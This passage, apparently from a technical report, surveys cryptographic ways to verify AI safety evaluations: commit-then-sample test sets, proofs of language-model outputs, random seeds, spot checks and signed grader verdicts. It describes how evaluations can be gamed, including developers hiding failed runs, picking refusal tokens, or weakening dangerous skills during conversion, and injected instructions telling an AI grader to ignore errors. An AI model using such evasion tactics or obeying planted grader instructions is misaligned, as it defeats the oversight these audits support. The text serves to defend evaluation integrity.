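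Known test questions are a problem even when nobody intends to cheat, because public benchmarks end up in training data. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) reports that searches for benchmark questions in training data have found overlaps of more than 45% on question-answering tests. GPT-4, an older model, could fill in a hidden answer option from the MMLU benchmark 57% of the time, well above chance.

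### Commit, then draw the questions, then prove

Luck and colleagues' remedy is mostly a matter of doing things in the right order:

1. The developer sends the auditor a commitment to its model.
2. The auditor draws a fresh set of test questions at random and sends them to the developer.
3. The developer runs the committed model on those questions and proves its score.

The developer must fix the model before seeing the questions, so it can't adapt the model to them. This makes the questions independent of the model, so ordinary statistics can relate the measured score to the model's true performance.

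The tool for this is Hoeffding's inequality. Suppose that the model's true error rate, over all the questions the auditor might have drawn, is ℓ, and that its measured error rate on n random questions is ℓ̂. Then

Pr(|ℓ̂ − ℓ| ≥ δ) ≤ 2e^(−2nδ²)

for any margin δ. To keep the right-hand side below α, the auditor needs

n ≥ ln(2/α) / (2δ²)

questions. For a margin of 3 percentage points and 99% confidence, δ is 0.03 and α is 0.01, which gives 5.298 / 0.0018, or 2,944 questions. A margin of 5 points takes only 1,060, but a margin of 1 point takes 26,492. The size of the model makes no difference to any of these numbers.

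Luck and colleagues turn this into a pass rule. If the regulator wants to approve models with a true error rate of up to t, it should set the pass mark at a measured error rate of t + δ to allow for chance. If t is 5% and δ is 3 percentage points, the pass mark is 8%. With 2,944 questions, a model with a true error rate of 5% or less will pass at least 99% of the time, and one with a true error rate above 11% will fail at least 99% of the time. Models in between could pass or fail. They suggest stricter settings, such as 10,000 questions for a margin of 2 points or 40,000 for a margin of 1 point, which bring the chance of a wrong decision below 1 in 1,000.

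Hoeffding's inequality assumes the worst case, so it often requires more questions than necessary. When failures are rare, a simpler calculation is enough. If a model fails none of 152 fresh questions, the regulator can be 99% confident that its true failure rate is below 3%, because a model that failed 3% of the time would pass all 152 with probability 0.97¹⁵², just under 1%.

The guarantee depends on conditions that would be hard to meet in a safety test. The questions have to be independent draws, and 3,000 questions written from 50 templates contain much less information than 3,000 independent ones. The questions also have to come from the population that the regulator cares about. Drawing 2,944 questions at random from a public pool of 10,000 doesn't help, because the developer can prepare for the whole pool. And people who try to misuse a model keep rewording their requests until something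 works, so their requests aren't a random sample.

Each set of questions also works only once, because the developer sees it during the audit. Luck and colleagues list three ways around this: auditors can keep collecting new data, use extra cryptography to hide the questions from the developer, or audit the model continuously on customers' requests. All three take money or effort. If an expert needs an hour to write a biosecurity question, writing 2,944 of them would take well over a year of full-time work.

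Repeated attempts weaken the guarantee further, because a developer that fails could commit to a slightly different model and ask for another set of questions. Meta tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. If 27 unacceptable models each have a 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 24%. An auditor who knows there will be 27 attempts can compensate by using about 4,775 questions in each. This requires an accurate count of attempts, which is easy to keep if every attempt goes through the same auditor and difficult if the developer can switch auditors.

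Luck and colleagues credit the right order, in which the provider commits to its model before seeing the test set, to a 2022 design by Kang and three others, all of whom later worked on ZkAudit. In that design, the provider commits to its model, the client commits to a test set, and both put money into escrow. The client then reveals the test set. If the provider doesn't prove the promised accuracy, it loses its deposit.

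*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies the same order to language models. The auditor decides what to measure, the developer commits to its weights, and the auditor then chooses the texts. The developer proves how well the model predicts each next token in those texts, which avoids the separate pass per token needed to generate answers. Proving the main operations of a 13-billion-parameter model took 131 seconds for a 512-token text. A safety audit could use the method to measure the probability the model assigns to a set of written refusals. That is useful evidence, but a model that assigns a refusal high probability may still comply in a long conversation.

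### Publishing the problems and hiding the answers

*P4Bench* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for mathematical reasoning, deals with leaked tests by publishing the problems and keeping the answers private. A company whose model solves a problem submits a zero-knowledge proof that its answer is correct, and anyone can check the proof without learning the answer. Nobody has to trust an organiser to keep a test set secret and report the scores honestly.

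This works because the problems are hard to solve but easy to check. One type is the discrete logarithm problem, which also protects the commitments described earlier. Finding the right power can take a very long search, but checking a suggested one is quick. The other type is Boolean satisfiability, where the task is to find true and false values that make a long logical formula true. The circuit only has to check an answer, so proofs are practical even for frontier models.

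The disadvantage is that the proof doesn't show which model produced the answer. A company could solve the problem with a different model, specialised software or a human expert, and the proof would look the same. In South and colleagues' system, by contrast, each proof ties the answer to H(W).

P4Bench also can't prove that a model failed. This hardly matters for a mathematics contest, where every company wants a high score. In a test of dangerous capabilities, though, a developer could get a reassuringly low score by not submitting the correct answers its model found. South and colleagues' method can prove that a model gave a particular answer, whether right or wrong.

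*TRUCE* (2024) has the owner of a private benchmark commit to it and then prove that each evaluation used the same questions, which is easier if the test runs inside an enclave. *CapBencher* proposes publishing benchmarks without fully disclosing the correct answers. It also warns that keeping a test private isn't enough if developers can submit repeatedly, because they can use the scores to gradually fit their models to the hidden questions.

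### Bad runs that never get a proof

In all of these systems, the developer decides what to prove, so it can still leave out bad runs. If it tests five versions of a model and proves only the four good scores, the regulator will receive four valid proofs with four different weight hashes and can't tell from them that there was a fifth version.

Luck and colleagues' order of events helps a little, because the auditor is involved before anybody knows the score. A developer that accepts the questions and then sends back no proof can't pretend the audit never took place, and in the escrow scheme it would lose its deposit. But it can test several versions of its model privately on similar questions and submit only the one that did best. The proof will give an accurate score for that version, and the regulator won't find out how the others did or how many there were.

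## Proving the outputs of large language models

In 2024, South and colleagues' software took 46 minutes to prove one pass through nanoGPT, a language model with 250,000 parameters. By November 2026, newer systems were proving the outputs of models with more than 30 billion parameters at dozens of tokens per second. These systems use proof methods suited to multiplying large grids of numbers, called matrices, which is most of a language model's computation.

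In *DeepProve*, Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) present what they call the first efficient system for proving a language model's complete answer, rather than a single token or one part of the calculation. The system uses the sum-check protocol for matrix multiplication and lookup arguments for steps that aren't sums or products.

### The sum-check protocol

Suppose one layer of a model multiplies an input matrix A by a weight matrix B to get C. Recalculating C takes eight multiplications if A and B are 2 × 2 matrices, but about 69 billion if they each have 4,096 rows and columns. Sum-check lets the regulator test the whole product with a few random numbers instead of recalculating it.

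The regulator starts by picking two random numbers, x = 2 and y = 3. It uses x to blend rows, multiplying the first row by 1 − x and the second by x, then adding them. For A this gives −1 · (1, 2) + 2 · (3, 4) = (5, 6). It uses y to blend columns in the same way, which for B gives −2 · (5, 7) + 3 · (6, 8) = (8, 10). Blending both the rows and the columns of C gives the single number 100. The regulator can now check one equation instead of all four entries of C. If C is right, multiplying the blends of A and B term by term and adding the results must also give 100, and it does: 5 · 8 + 6 · 10 = 100.

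The regulator still can't check that equation directly, because B is secret. So the developer sends a polynomial that contains both terms of the sum:

g(k) = (5 + k)(8 + 2k) = 40 + 18k + 2k²

Setting k to 0 gives the first term, 40, and setting it to 1 gives the second, 60. The regulator checks that they add up to 100 and then picks another random number, say k = 4. Here g(4) is 144, which has to equal 9 · 16, where the 9 comes from A and the 16 from B. The developer can prove the 16 using its commitment to the weights. The 9 becomes a claim about the previous layer's output, which the two sides test with another sum-check. They work backwards through the model this way until they reach the prompt. Peng and colleagues note that this approach fits neural networks well because they are built in layers.

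Suppose the developer changes the 50 in C to 51. The blend of C becomes 106, so the developer needs a polynomial whose values at k = 0 and k = 1 add up to 106, such as 40 + 18k + 8k². At k = 4 this gives 240 instead of 144. Two different polynomials rarely agree at a random point, so the cheat almost never works when k is drawn from a realistic range.

The number of rounds grows slowly with the length of the row. A row of 4,096 numbers takes 12 rounds, and the developer sends three numbers in each. The developer can replace the regulator's random choices with a hash of everything sent so far, so the two sides don't have to be online at the same time. Plain sum-check reveals a few values like the 9 and the 16, and a system that has to protect the weights must mask those values.

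### Lookup arguments

Functions that aren't sums or products need tables, as ReLU did in South and colleagues' circuits. The best-known such function in language models is softmax, which sets how much weight the model gives each earlier word when it processes a word. Softmax raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each raw score, then divides each result by the sum of the results. This gives positive shares that add up to 1, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become shares of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9%.

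A proof system can store the powers of e in a table, multiplied by 100 and rounded to whole numbers, so that the entry for 2 is 739, the entry for 1 is 272 and the entry for 0 is 100. These entries add up to 1,111. The developer claims that the first entry's share of this total is 665 thousandths. The circuit checks the division by multiplying 665 by 1,111 to get 738,815 and confirming that this falls short of 739,000 by less than 1,111.

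A popular way to prove that every pair came from the table, called LogUp, first combines each pair into one number and then compares two sums of fractions. Say that the table contains 1, 2 and 3, and the model looked up 2, 2 and 3. The developer commits to how often it used each entry, and the regulator tests this equation at a random X:

1/(X − 2) + 1/(X − 2) + 1/(X − 3) = 0/(X − 1) + 2/(X − 2) + 1/(X − 3)

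At X = 5, both sides are 7/6. If the developer had used a 4, which isn't in the table, the left side could be 1/3 + 1/3 + 1, or 5/3. The developer committed to its counts before it knew X, so it can't adjust them to match.

LogUp can fail to catch false entries when a large model requires too many lookups. The arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime p, so p copies of the same fraction add up to zero, and a false entry used exactly p times would vanish from the equation. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses a prime of about 2.1 billion because small numbers make the proof faster. But running a 16,384-token text through a 32-billion-parameter model takes about 700 billion lookups, so *Sable* splits them into batches smaller than p.

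*OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) packages proofs of functions like softmax as reusable parts that developers can assemble for different types of model.

### Checking a whole answer in one pass

A language model writes one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the earlier ones. Gailly and colleagues explain that following this process inside a proof takes a lot of computation, because the circuit either grows with the square of the answer's length or has to simulate the computer's memory.

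DeepProve instead certifies the finished answer. A transformer calculates the scores at each position using only that position and the ones before it, so running it once on the prompt and the finished answer reproduces the scores behind every token it chose. If the prompt is "The capital of France is" and the answer is "Paris.", the proof checks that "Paris" had the highest score after "is" and that the full stop had the highest score after "Paris". Its public code covers every step, from the numbers that represent each input token to the choice of the highest-scoring next token.

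*zkAgent* (Wang, Lou et al., 2026) applies the same idea to AI agents, whose transcripts alternate between the model's words and results from tools such as a web search. The tool results need separate proofs, such as proof that a text came from a particular website over an encrypted connection or that a program ran correctly. These proofs would be useful in safety tests, because a developer could otherwise make a model look less capable by feeding it fake error messages. Wang and colleagues generated a proof of a real session with a coding assistant in under 100 seconds, and checking it took 0.28 seconds.

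### From an hour to a fraction of a second

According to *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang), an early system called ZKML took about an hour to prove one pass through GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. In 2024, zkLLM extended this to models with 13 billion parameters. *DiFR* (2025) puts zkLLM's proving time at 803 seconds per pass and repeats an estimate that a 2,000-token answer would take 18 days. That estimate assumes a separate pass for each token, which DeepProve avoids. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) cut the proving time for GPT-2 to under 25 seconds, about 185 times faster than ZKML.

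DeepProve proves about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. Checking a proof takes between 1 and 3.7 seconds. Splitting the work between machines raises the top rate to 1,855 tokens a minute, but the model used is not named. All these rates come without a model size or a description of the hardware, and Gemma 3 models range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. zkAgent takes 0.40 seconds per token for GPT-2, or 150 tokens a minute, which is similar to DeepProve's 174.

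Wang and colleagues say that zkAgent is 767 times faster than zkGPT, which would mean that zkGPT needs about 307 seconds per token, not the 25 that Qu and colleagues reported. The most likely explanation is that Wang and colleagues compared the two systems on a much longer text than Qu and colleagues used.

In August 2026, a startup called Attestable announced much higher rates for a much larger model, Gemma 4 31B. *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, by noze, reports that the company's system proved 53 tokens a second for a single 16,000-token text on one H100, a data-centre GPU, and 77 a second for four shorter texts at once. Attestable calls these "alpha results". The system handles texts of up to 16,000 tokens, a sixteenth of what the model can take, and replaces the model's matrix multiplications with whole-number versions. The company hadn't named its proof system or released anything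 outsiders could test, so noze could not check its security claims.

Two systems with public code followed in November. Solberg's Sable proved a 4,096-token text for Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, or 44 tokens a second. Anthropic's FlashProve proved inference for the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick at about 111 tokens a second on one H100. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify whether companies comply with "AI pacing requirements".

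The table shows how long each system would take to prove the example from earlier, an evaluation with 1,000 tasks of 100,000 tokens each, or 10⁸ tokens in all. It assumes that the published rates hold for the whole evaluation.

| System | Model | Tokens per second | Time for 10⁸ tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | 0.04 | 79 years |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 | 1.4 | 2.2 years |
| zkAgent | GPT-2 | 2.5 | 1.3 years |
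| DeepProve | GPT-2 | 2.9 | 1.1 years |
| DeepProve on several machines | GPT-2 or Gemma 3 | 31 | 37 days |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 44 | 26 days |
| Attestable | Gemma 4 31B | 53 | 22 days |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 111 | 10 days |

The 1,000 tasks are independent, so 22 GPUs could do Attestable's 22 days of work in one day. Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents. At that rate, the whole run would cost about $1,560.

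### What the rates mean for frontier models

The published rates are for texts much shorter than the tasks in this example. Sable's longest text was 16,384 tokens, and FlashProve works on windows of 1,024. Longer texts take longer to prove per token, because each token has to attend to all the earlier ones. Solberg reports that attention makes up about half of the work at 16,384 tokens. If the attention work per token keeps growing in proportion to length, each token in a 100,000-token text would take about 3.5 times as long to prove as one in a 16,384-token text, and the whole evaluation would take Sable about 100 days on one GPU.

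Sable also doesn't hide the weights. Solberg calculates that a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs of this kind, and covering 10⁸ tokens in pieces of 4,096 would take about 24,400 proofs, so a developer with a secret model can't use Sable as it stands. FlashProve hides the weights, but by default each proof checks only the one token that follows its 1,024-token window. An optional setting checks every token of a saved reply, but by a looser standard.

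All the models in the table have publicly available weights, and proving the outputs of the best closed models could take much more computation. Parameter counts are a poor guide to how much more. Llama 4 Maverick has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 16 billion for each token, so it takes less computation per token than Qwen2.5-32B.

The ratio of proving time to running time is more useful. For Sable it is between 41 and 50. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) puts it at between 71 and 93 for FlashProve, relative to the time the same model takes to read a text on an efficient server. At a ratio of 70, a developer that spent 100 GPU-hours on an evaluation would need about 7,000 more to prove it. Almost nobody would accept that overhead for every question to a chatbot, but a regulator might reasonably demand it for a few important evaluations. *Beyond Training* concludes that the overhead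 of such proofs is orders of magnitude too high, which looks too pessimistic for that use if the ratio holds for frontier models and long texts. Enclaves would still add far less overhead.

### The proved model and the tested model

GPUs normally use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round after each step. With three digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if the two 4s are added first, the sum is 1,000 + 8 = 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. The result depends on the order of the additions, and on a GPU that order can depend on how many other requests it is handling.

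Most proof systems avoid this by converting the model to whole numbers, as South and colleagues' software does. This step, called quantisation, makes the calculation repeatable but changes the model's outputs. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores that models gave to every possible next token and added up the differences. Running the same model in different batch sizes changed the scores by a total of at most 10.9, whereas converting a model to 8-bit numbers changed them by at least 3,499.

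Many of these changes affect which token the model ranks first. On a set of Wikipedia articles, Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time, so the two versions will soon write different answers. Overall ability changes less. Solberg's whole-number versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and within 1.7 points on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

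A developer therefore has to run the evaluation on the converted model, because it can't use that model to prove transcripts from its normal one. A gap of 1.6 points could change the result of a safety test with a pass mark. If the limit is 15% of dangerous tasks, the original might complete 16% and the converted version 14.4%, so only the converted version would pass. A dishonest developer could also look for a conversion that damages the dangerous skill. Serving the converted model to customers as well would solve both problems, if the developer accepts the loss of quality.

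Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose proving the actual floating-point calculation instead. They designed the method for training, but it could in principle work for evaluations. While the GPUs run, the developer hashes selected intermediate results from each layer and publishes the Merkle roots. An auditor later picks a step to check. The developer reruns that step and feeds the intermediate results into a proof, which checks them against the roots and recalculates a random selection using the GPU's rounding rules.

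This only works if the rerun matches the original bit for bit. In tests with a 7-billion-parameter model, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that forcing GPUs to do this added 1.6% to 8.2% to training time. They estimate that hashing would add another 0.5% to 1.5%. These figures exclude the overhead of making the proofs. Developers often split a single layer of a large model across several GPUs, which makes exact repetition much harder. Existing fixes slow communication between the GPUs by 64% to 89%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a working prototype is about three years away and list 13 unsolved problems. They also consider whole-number proofs good enough for checking a model's answers, which seems reasonable for a customer but less so for a regulator with a strict pass mark.

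Song's FlashProve-Next also works with the original floating-point model but doesn't need exact repetition of the calculation. It checks each sampled piece against a reference value and accepts any difference that ordinary rounding could explain. Song tested it mainly on small models, and each proof for a 0.6-billion-parameter model took 450 seconds of GPU time.

### Random choices

Language models usually choose each token at random, in proportion to its probability. Suppose a model given a dangerous request starts its answer with "Sure" 70% of the time and "Sorry" 30% of the time. A dishonest developer could pick "Sorry" every time and claim that chance produced it. Pal and colleagues point out that a provider can make this claim about any token with a probability above zero.

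Pal and colleagues don't worry much about a provider cheating on the random choice of tokens, because it would save hardly any money. A developer under evaluation has a different motive, since choosing the right tokens could turn a failed safety test into a pass.

DeepProve always takes the highest-scoring token, which prevents this trick but can hide dangerous behaviour. A model that refuses 60% of the time and complies 40% may refuse in every test under that rule, then comply with many real users. FlashProve doesn't check random choices.

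Sable's approach is better for evaluations. The regulator supplies a random number, and the software turns it into a seed, which determines every random choice. If "Sure" covers the range from 0 to 0.7, "Sorry" covers the rest, and the seed produces 0.82 for the first token, the model has to write "Sorry". The proof also covers this step. The regulator should send its number only after the developer has committed to the model, and the developer must not be able to influence the seed. Song's system mixes in a number from the provider, and Song acknowledges that a provider could try many numbers until it gets an answer it likes. Even if the developer can't influence the seed, it could request a new one after every bad result, so the regulator needs to count the requests.

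### Spot checks

The regulator can cut the cost by having the developer prove only a random sample. The developer first commits to all its transcripts, and the regulator then chooses which ones it must prove. If a fraction f of the transcripts is false, each random check misses the false ones with probability 1 − f. The probability that k checks find at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If half of the transcripts are false, seven checks will catch the developer with 99% probability. If only 1% are false, it takes 459.

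Checking a random sample works well when the developer has to falsify many transcripts to change the result. For example, if a model completes 20% of 1,000 dangerous tasks and has to score below 15%, the developer would have to turn at least 51 successes into failures, which is 5.1% of the transcripts. Checking 88 random tasks would catch this with 99% probability. At Attestable's rate, proving those 88 would take about two days on one GPU, compared with 22 days for all 1,000.

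Spot checks are poor at finding a single false record. If one of the 1,000 transcripts is false, 88 checks have less than a 9% chance of finding it, and the regulator would have to check 990 for a 99% chance. Likewise, if one of a developer's 40 evaluation records is false, checking four finds it only 10% of the time. When a single successful break-in matters, the regulator would do better to demand a proof of every transcript from that test and save spot checks for less important tests.

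The regulator should also choose which calculations to sample. Many systems generate the sample by hashing the developer's commitment, which lets the developer change something trivial and hash again until the sample misses the false parts. Song's system is designed to withstand up to 2⁶⁴ such attempts, and it takes 105 samples from each of three groups of calculations to keep the risk of successful cheating below about one in a trillion.

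Even with that many samples, Song's default settings guarantee detection only when at least half of the work in a group is bad. Lowering that threshold to 10% takes 691 samples per group and about 6.6 times as much computation for the proof. Such guarantees are good enough to catch a company that secretly serves a cheaper model, as Song intended. But a developer could falsify a single token by changing "Sure" to "Sorry" at the start of an answer, then let the model generate the rest of the refusal without tampering. Song acknowledges that the system isn't guaranteed to catch such small changes. In a safety test, the regulator should therefore sample whole transcripts and have the developer prove every token in each one.

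## Evaluations that depend on human judgement or experiments

Systems like DeepProve and Sable can prove what a model wrote, but many safety evaluations also need people to judge it. *Section 2*, an outside summary of Anthropic's tests of its Mythos Preview model, describes examples from biology. In a virology trial, participants who used the model made an average of 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those who used the older Opus 4.6. In another trial, judges found no plans for a biological catastrophe that were likely to succeed and owed a lot to the model's help. Even if a developer could prove that the model wrote every token recorded in these trials, the regulator would still have to take the developer's word for what the judges decided.

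A proof can't check an expert's judgement the way it checks a matrix multiplication. Sum-check tests a calculation at random points that weren't part of the model's run, as when the regulator added −1 times one row of a matrix to 2 times another. This works because any numbers can be multiplied. A virologist can grade either of two transcripts, but nobody can grade −1 times one transcript plus 2 times the other.

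### Computations that consult an oracle

Cryptographers model an expert, a laboratory test or an online service as an oracle, a function f that answers questions without revealing how it reached the answers. An oracle-aided computation is an ordinary program that can put questions to f as it runs. The developer's claim then has this form:

there is a secret w for which Dᶠ(x, w) = 1

Here D is the program, x is the public part of the claim, and 1 means that D accepts. In a safety evaluation, x could be the statement that an expert found at most 5 of 100 transcripts dangerous. The secret w would be the transcripts, and D would send each one to the expert and count how many the expert judged dangerous.

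In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız use examples from medicine. An employer wants to know whether an employee is fit to work at heights, but a doctor has to judge this from medical records that the employer shouldn't see. A company considering an AI-designed drug wants evidence of its properties, but the laboratory test needs a physical sample, and anyone with a sample can work out the molecule's secret structure.

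Evaluations that depend on human judgement or experiments are hard to check quickly, even when nothing is secret. Suppose a result depends on 1,000 answers from an expert, and one wrong answer could change it. If a dishonest developer alters only one answer, a spot check will probably miss it. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) proved in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* that no protocol solves this problem for every oracle (a source of answers, like the expert, that can only be queried).

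Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız proved that a verifier cannot check every oracle-aided computation without learning the secret, even with plenty of time.

### The impossibility theorem

The theorem is set in the random oracle model, where f is a function picked at random from all possible functions. Its outputs are random, but the same input always gives the same output. Chiesa and colleagues proved that, in this model, there is an oracle-aided computation that has no witness-hiding argument, even if the prover and verifier can both run for much longer than the computation.

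An argument is a proof that a cheater with realistic computing power can't fake. The witness is the secret w. Witness hiding is weaker than zero knowledge because it allows the verifier to learn a lot about w, as long as the verifier can't recover all of it or find another secret that would support the same claim. When the secret is hard to find from public information, as it is here, every zero-knowledge proof also hides the witness. The theorem therefore rules out zero-knowledge proofs for this computation too.

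The computation uses a table with 2ᵐ rows and m columns, and the oracle fills each cell with a random 0 or 1. The prover claims that some row is all zeros, and the secret is that row's label. With m = 3, the eight rows are labelled 000 to 111. Each has a 1 in 8 chance of being all zeros, so the chance that none of them is all zeros is (7/8)⁸, or about 34%. With m = 128, someone who knows the label can check the claim by reading 128 cells, but someone who doesn't has no better method than trying the 2¹²⁸ rows.

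In the drug example, each row is a molecule, each column is a laboratory test, and a zero means the molecule passed. Reading a cell requires naming its row, just as ordering a test requires handing over the molecule.

Suppose a protocol is meant to prove the claim without revealing the label, and the table has no all-zero row. A cheating prover picks a row at random, say 101, and pretends that its cells are all zero. It then runs the honest prover's software on this altered table, while the verifier consults the real one.

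In a second possible world, row 101 really is all zeros and the prover is honest. The prover sends the same messages in both worlds, and the real tables differ only in row 101. A verifier that never looks at that row can't tell the worlds apart, so it reaches the same verdict in both, though it should accept only in the second. A verifier that can't be fooled must therefore look at row 101. In a large table it has almost no chance of picking that row at random, so it must have learned the secret label.

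The proof also shows that, for a large table, the chances of rejecting an honest prover, accepting a false claim and giving away the secret add up to more than 0.36. All three must be close to zero for a protocol to be usable.

Adding a second AI doesn't help. In a debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge. If both know the secret, a dishonest one can reveal it to the judge. If only one knows it, the judge and the other debater together act as a single verifier, and the theorem applies to them.

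### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out a method that works for every oracle-aided computation, but it leaves open whether a particular safety evaluation can be checked in private. Real graders aren't random. An expert who finds one transcript harmless will probably say the same about a near-copy, and a protocol might be able to use that regularity. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, showed that if the oracle's answers follow a low-degree polynomial, the verifier can check a whole computation with a single question to the oracle. Their result concerns speed and doesn't address secrecy.

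The theorem also matters less if the developer only wants to hide its weights, because a grader needs only the transcripts. If the developer is willing to show the transcripts to the regulator, the regulator can hire its own expert to regrade them. The difficulty arises when the transcripts are sensitive, because they contain instructions for making a pathogen or reveal how the company prompts its models.

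Chen and colleagues also found a way to quickly check "robust" computations, whose results stay the same even if a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong. The regulator can then spot-check the answers, just as it can spot-check transcripts. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) makes these protocols more efficient.

But the regulator has to read the transcripts it regrades, so regrading doesn't keep them secret. Regrading also doesn't apply when a single success matters, because the result then isn't robust.

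### Signed answers

The verifier in the impossibility proof has to visit the secret row because it has no other way to find out whether the cells there are zero, and digital signatures provide one. The grader uses a private signing key to attach a short string, the signature, to a message. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but forging one without the private key is infeasible.

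A signed oracle returns each answer with a signature that covers both the question and the answer. Chiesa and colleagues use it like this:

1. The developer runs D, sends each question to the grader, and saves the answer and signature.
2. The developer keeps these records secret. It proves in zero knowledge that it has them, that every signature is valid, and that D accepts when it gets these answers.
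3. The regulator checks the proof using the grader's public key.

The proof in step 2 no longer involves an oracle. Checking signatures and running D on saved answers are ordinary computations, so ordinary zero-knowledge proofs can handle them. If the claim is false, at least one saved answer must differ from the grader's real answer, which means the developer forged a signature.

This works for every oracle-aided computation if collision-resistant hash functions exist, an assumption that commitments and Merkle trees already rely on. The regulator's job is also quick, because its work grows only with the logarithm of the computation's length and it contacts the oracle just once, to get the public key. One round of the basic protocol may catch a cheat only a quarter of the time, so the two sides repeat it. After 128 repetitions, a cheat has about a 1 in 10¹⁶ chance of getting through. Chiesa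 and colleagues kept the design simple to show that such a protocol is possible, and expect modern proof systems to make it efficient.

Their protocol is interactive, so it convinces only the regulator who takes part. Goldwasser and Kalai (2026), in *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation*, independently used signed answers to make short proofs that anyone can check, even after the grader has gone out of business. The developer can also extend such a proof as a conversation with the model continues, without redoing the earlier part. They focus on short proofs rather than secrecy and rely on a different assumption, that the Learning with Errors problem is hard.

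### Trusting the signer

With signatures, the regulator has to trust the grader. A valid signature proves that the grader gave an answer, but a bribed grader can sign a false one. The grader must also guard its signing key, because a developer who obtained it could sign its own verdicts. If the developer pays the grader, the grader has the same conflict of interest as an auditor paid by the company it audits.

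The developer also has to trust the grader, because the grader sees every question. In a safety test, the questions contain the transcripts that the protocol hides from the regulator.

A signature also doesn't show where the graded material came from. A laboratory can sign the result for the sample it received, but it may not know whether the developer sent the right one. For transcripts, the developer would also have to prove that the committed model wrote them, with the overhead described in the previous section. A trial with human participants is even harder to verify, because the developer could recruit people who barely try. An independent party would have to choose the participants and sign a record of what they typed.

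### Programs, outside models and human experts

Chiesa and colleagues don't discuss grading safety tests. Extending their result to grading is an inference, and how well the extension works depends on the grader.

The easiest grader is a fixed program, such as one that compares multiple-choice answers with a key. The program is an ordinary computation, so the developer can include it in the proof and nobody has to sign anything. The same is true of a grading model if the developer can run it and has committed to its weights. The model has to process every transcript, so proving the grades could take about as much computation as proving the transcripts. The regulator should fix the grading model and its instructions in advance, since Messing found that the choice of AI judge can matter more than anything else.

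If the grader is another company's model, accessed over the internet, the developer can't prove that the model's verdicts were computed correctly because it doesn't have the weights. The other company would have to sign each verdict, and the signature should also cover the grading instructions and the model's version. Goldwasser and Kalai suggest something similar for databases, where the version number can be part of the question.

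The other company, which might be a competitor, would also see the transcripts. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes an AI auditor that runs inside secure hardware, and the hardware signs the auditor's verdicts. The auditor can send harder questions to an outside model such as GPT or Gemini, but Rowstron acknowledges that this means trusting the provider with some of the private data.

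AI graders have two further weaknesses. First, the material they grade can contain instructions aimed at them, such as an order to ignore errors. Rowstron considers it infeasible to keep such instructions out without making the audit worse, and relies on a signed record of everything the auditor read so that they can be discovered later. Second, an AI grader may give different answers to the same question, while the theorem assumes that an oracle always gives the same one. If a grader passes a borderline transcript 30% of the time, a developer who submits it five times has an 83% chance of getting at least one signed pass. The provider could return its old verdict for a repeated transcript, but the developer could get a new one by changing a comma.

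A human expert can sign verdicts with a personal key. The main problem is that an honest expert can still be wrong. Chen and colleagues suggest asking several people and taking the majority answer. If each of three experts is wrong 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. Majority voting doesn't help with mistakes that all the experts share, such as overlooking a new way to make a toxin. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the British government's AI Security Institute, treats these shared errors as a weak point of debates between AIs too.

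### Verdicts the developer leaves out

A signature shows what the grader decided, but it doesn't show that the developer disclosed every verdict. The developer only has to prove that it holds some set of signed verdicts that supports its claim, so it can leave out runs with unfavorable verdicts.

An outside grader knows which runs it graded, and it could number its signatures so that a regulator who receives numbers 1 to 40 and 42 knows to ask about 41. It would also have to tell the regulator its latest number, or the developer could drop the last few verdicts unnoticed. Graders could keep receipts for the records they graded, which would let them show that one is missing from the developer's log. But the developer could still send its worst runs to a grader the regulator doesn't know about, or never send them to a grader.

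## Proving that nothing was left out of a committed database

Valid membership paths don't prove that the developer has disclosed every record the regulator asked for. *Notarized Agents* (2026), a proposal for signed receipts of what AI agents do, points out that even an honest operator can miss records, for instance because the index it searches is incomplete.

Authenticated data structures solve this problem, but most assume an honest owner. In the usual set-up, used in *Optimal Verification of Operations on Dynamic Sets* (Papamanthou, Tamassia and Triandopoulos, 2010), a trusted source owns the data and an untrusted server answers questions about it. For example, a shop might keep its price list on a rented server and publish a short digest of the list. The server proves each answer against the digest, so it can't hide a price from customers. These proofs can stay the same size however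 much data the database holds, as in the design described in *qedb* (Botta, Bottoni and colleagues, 2025).

The shop has no reason to build its own digest incorrectly, so customers don't check how it was built. An AI developer is both the source and the server, and it might gain from an incorrectly built digest. The regulator therefore needs a proof that the digest was built correctly, as well as a proof of each answer.

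### Eight runs in a sorted tree

Suppose a developer runs a dangerous-capability test eight times and gets scores of 41, 48, 55, 62, 70, 77, 83 and 90, where higher means more dangerous. The regulator wants every run that scored 75 or above.

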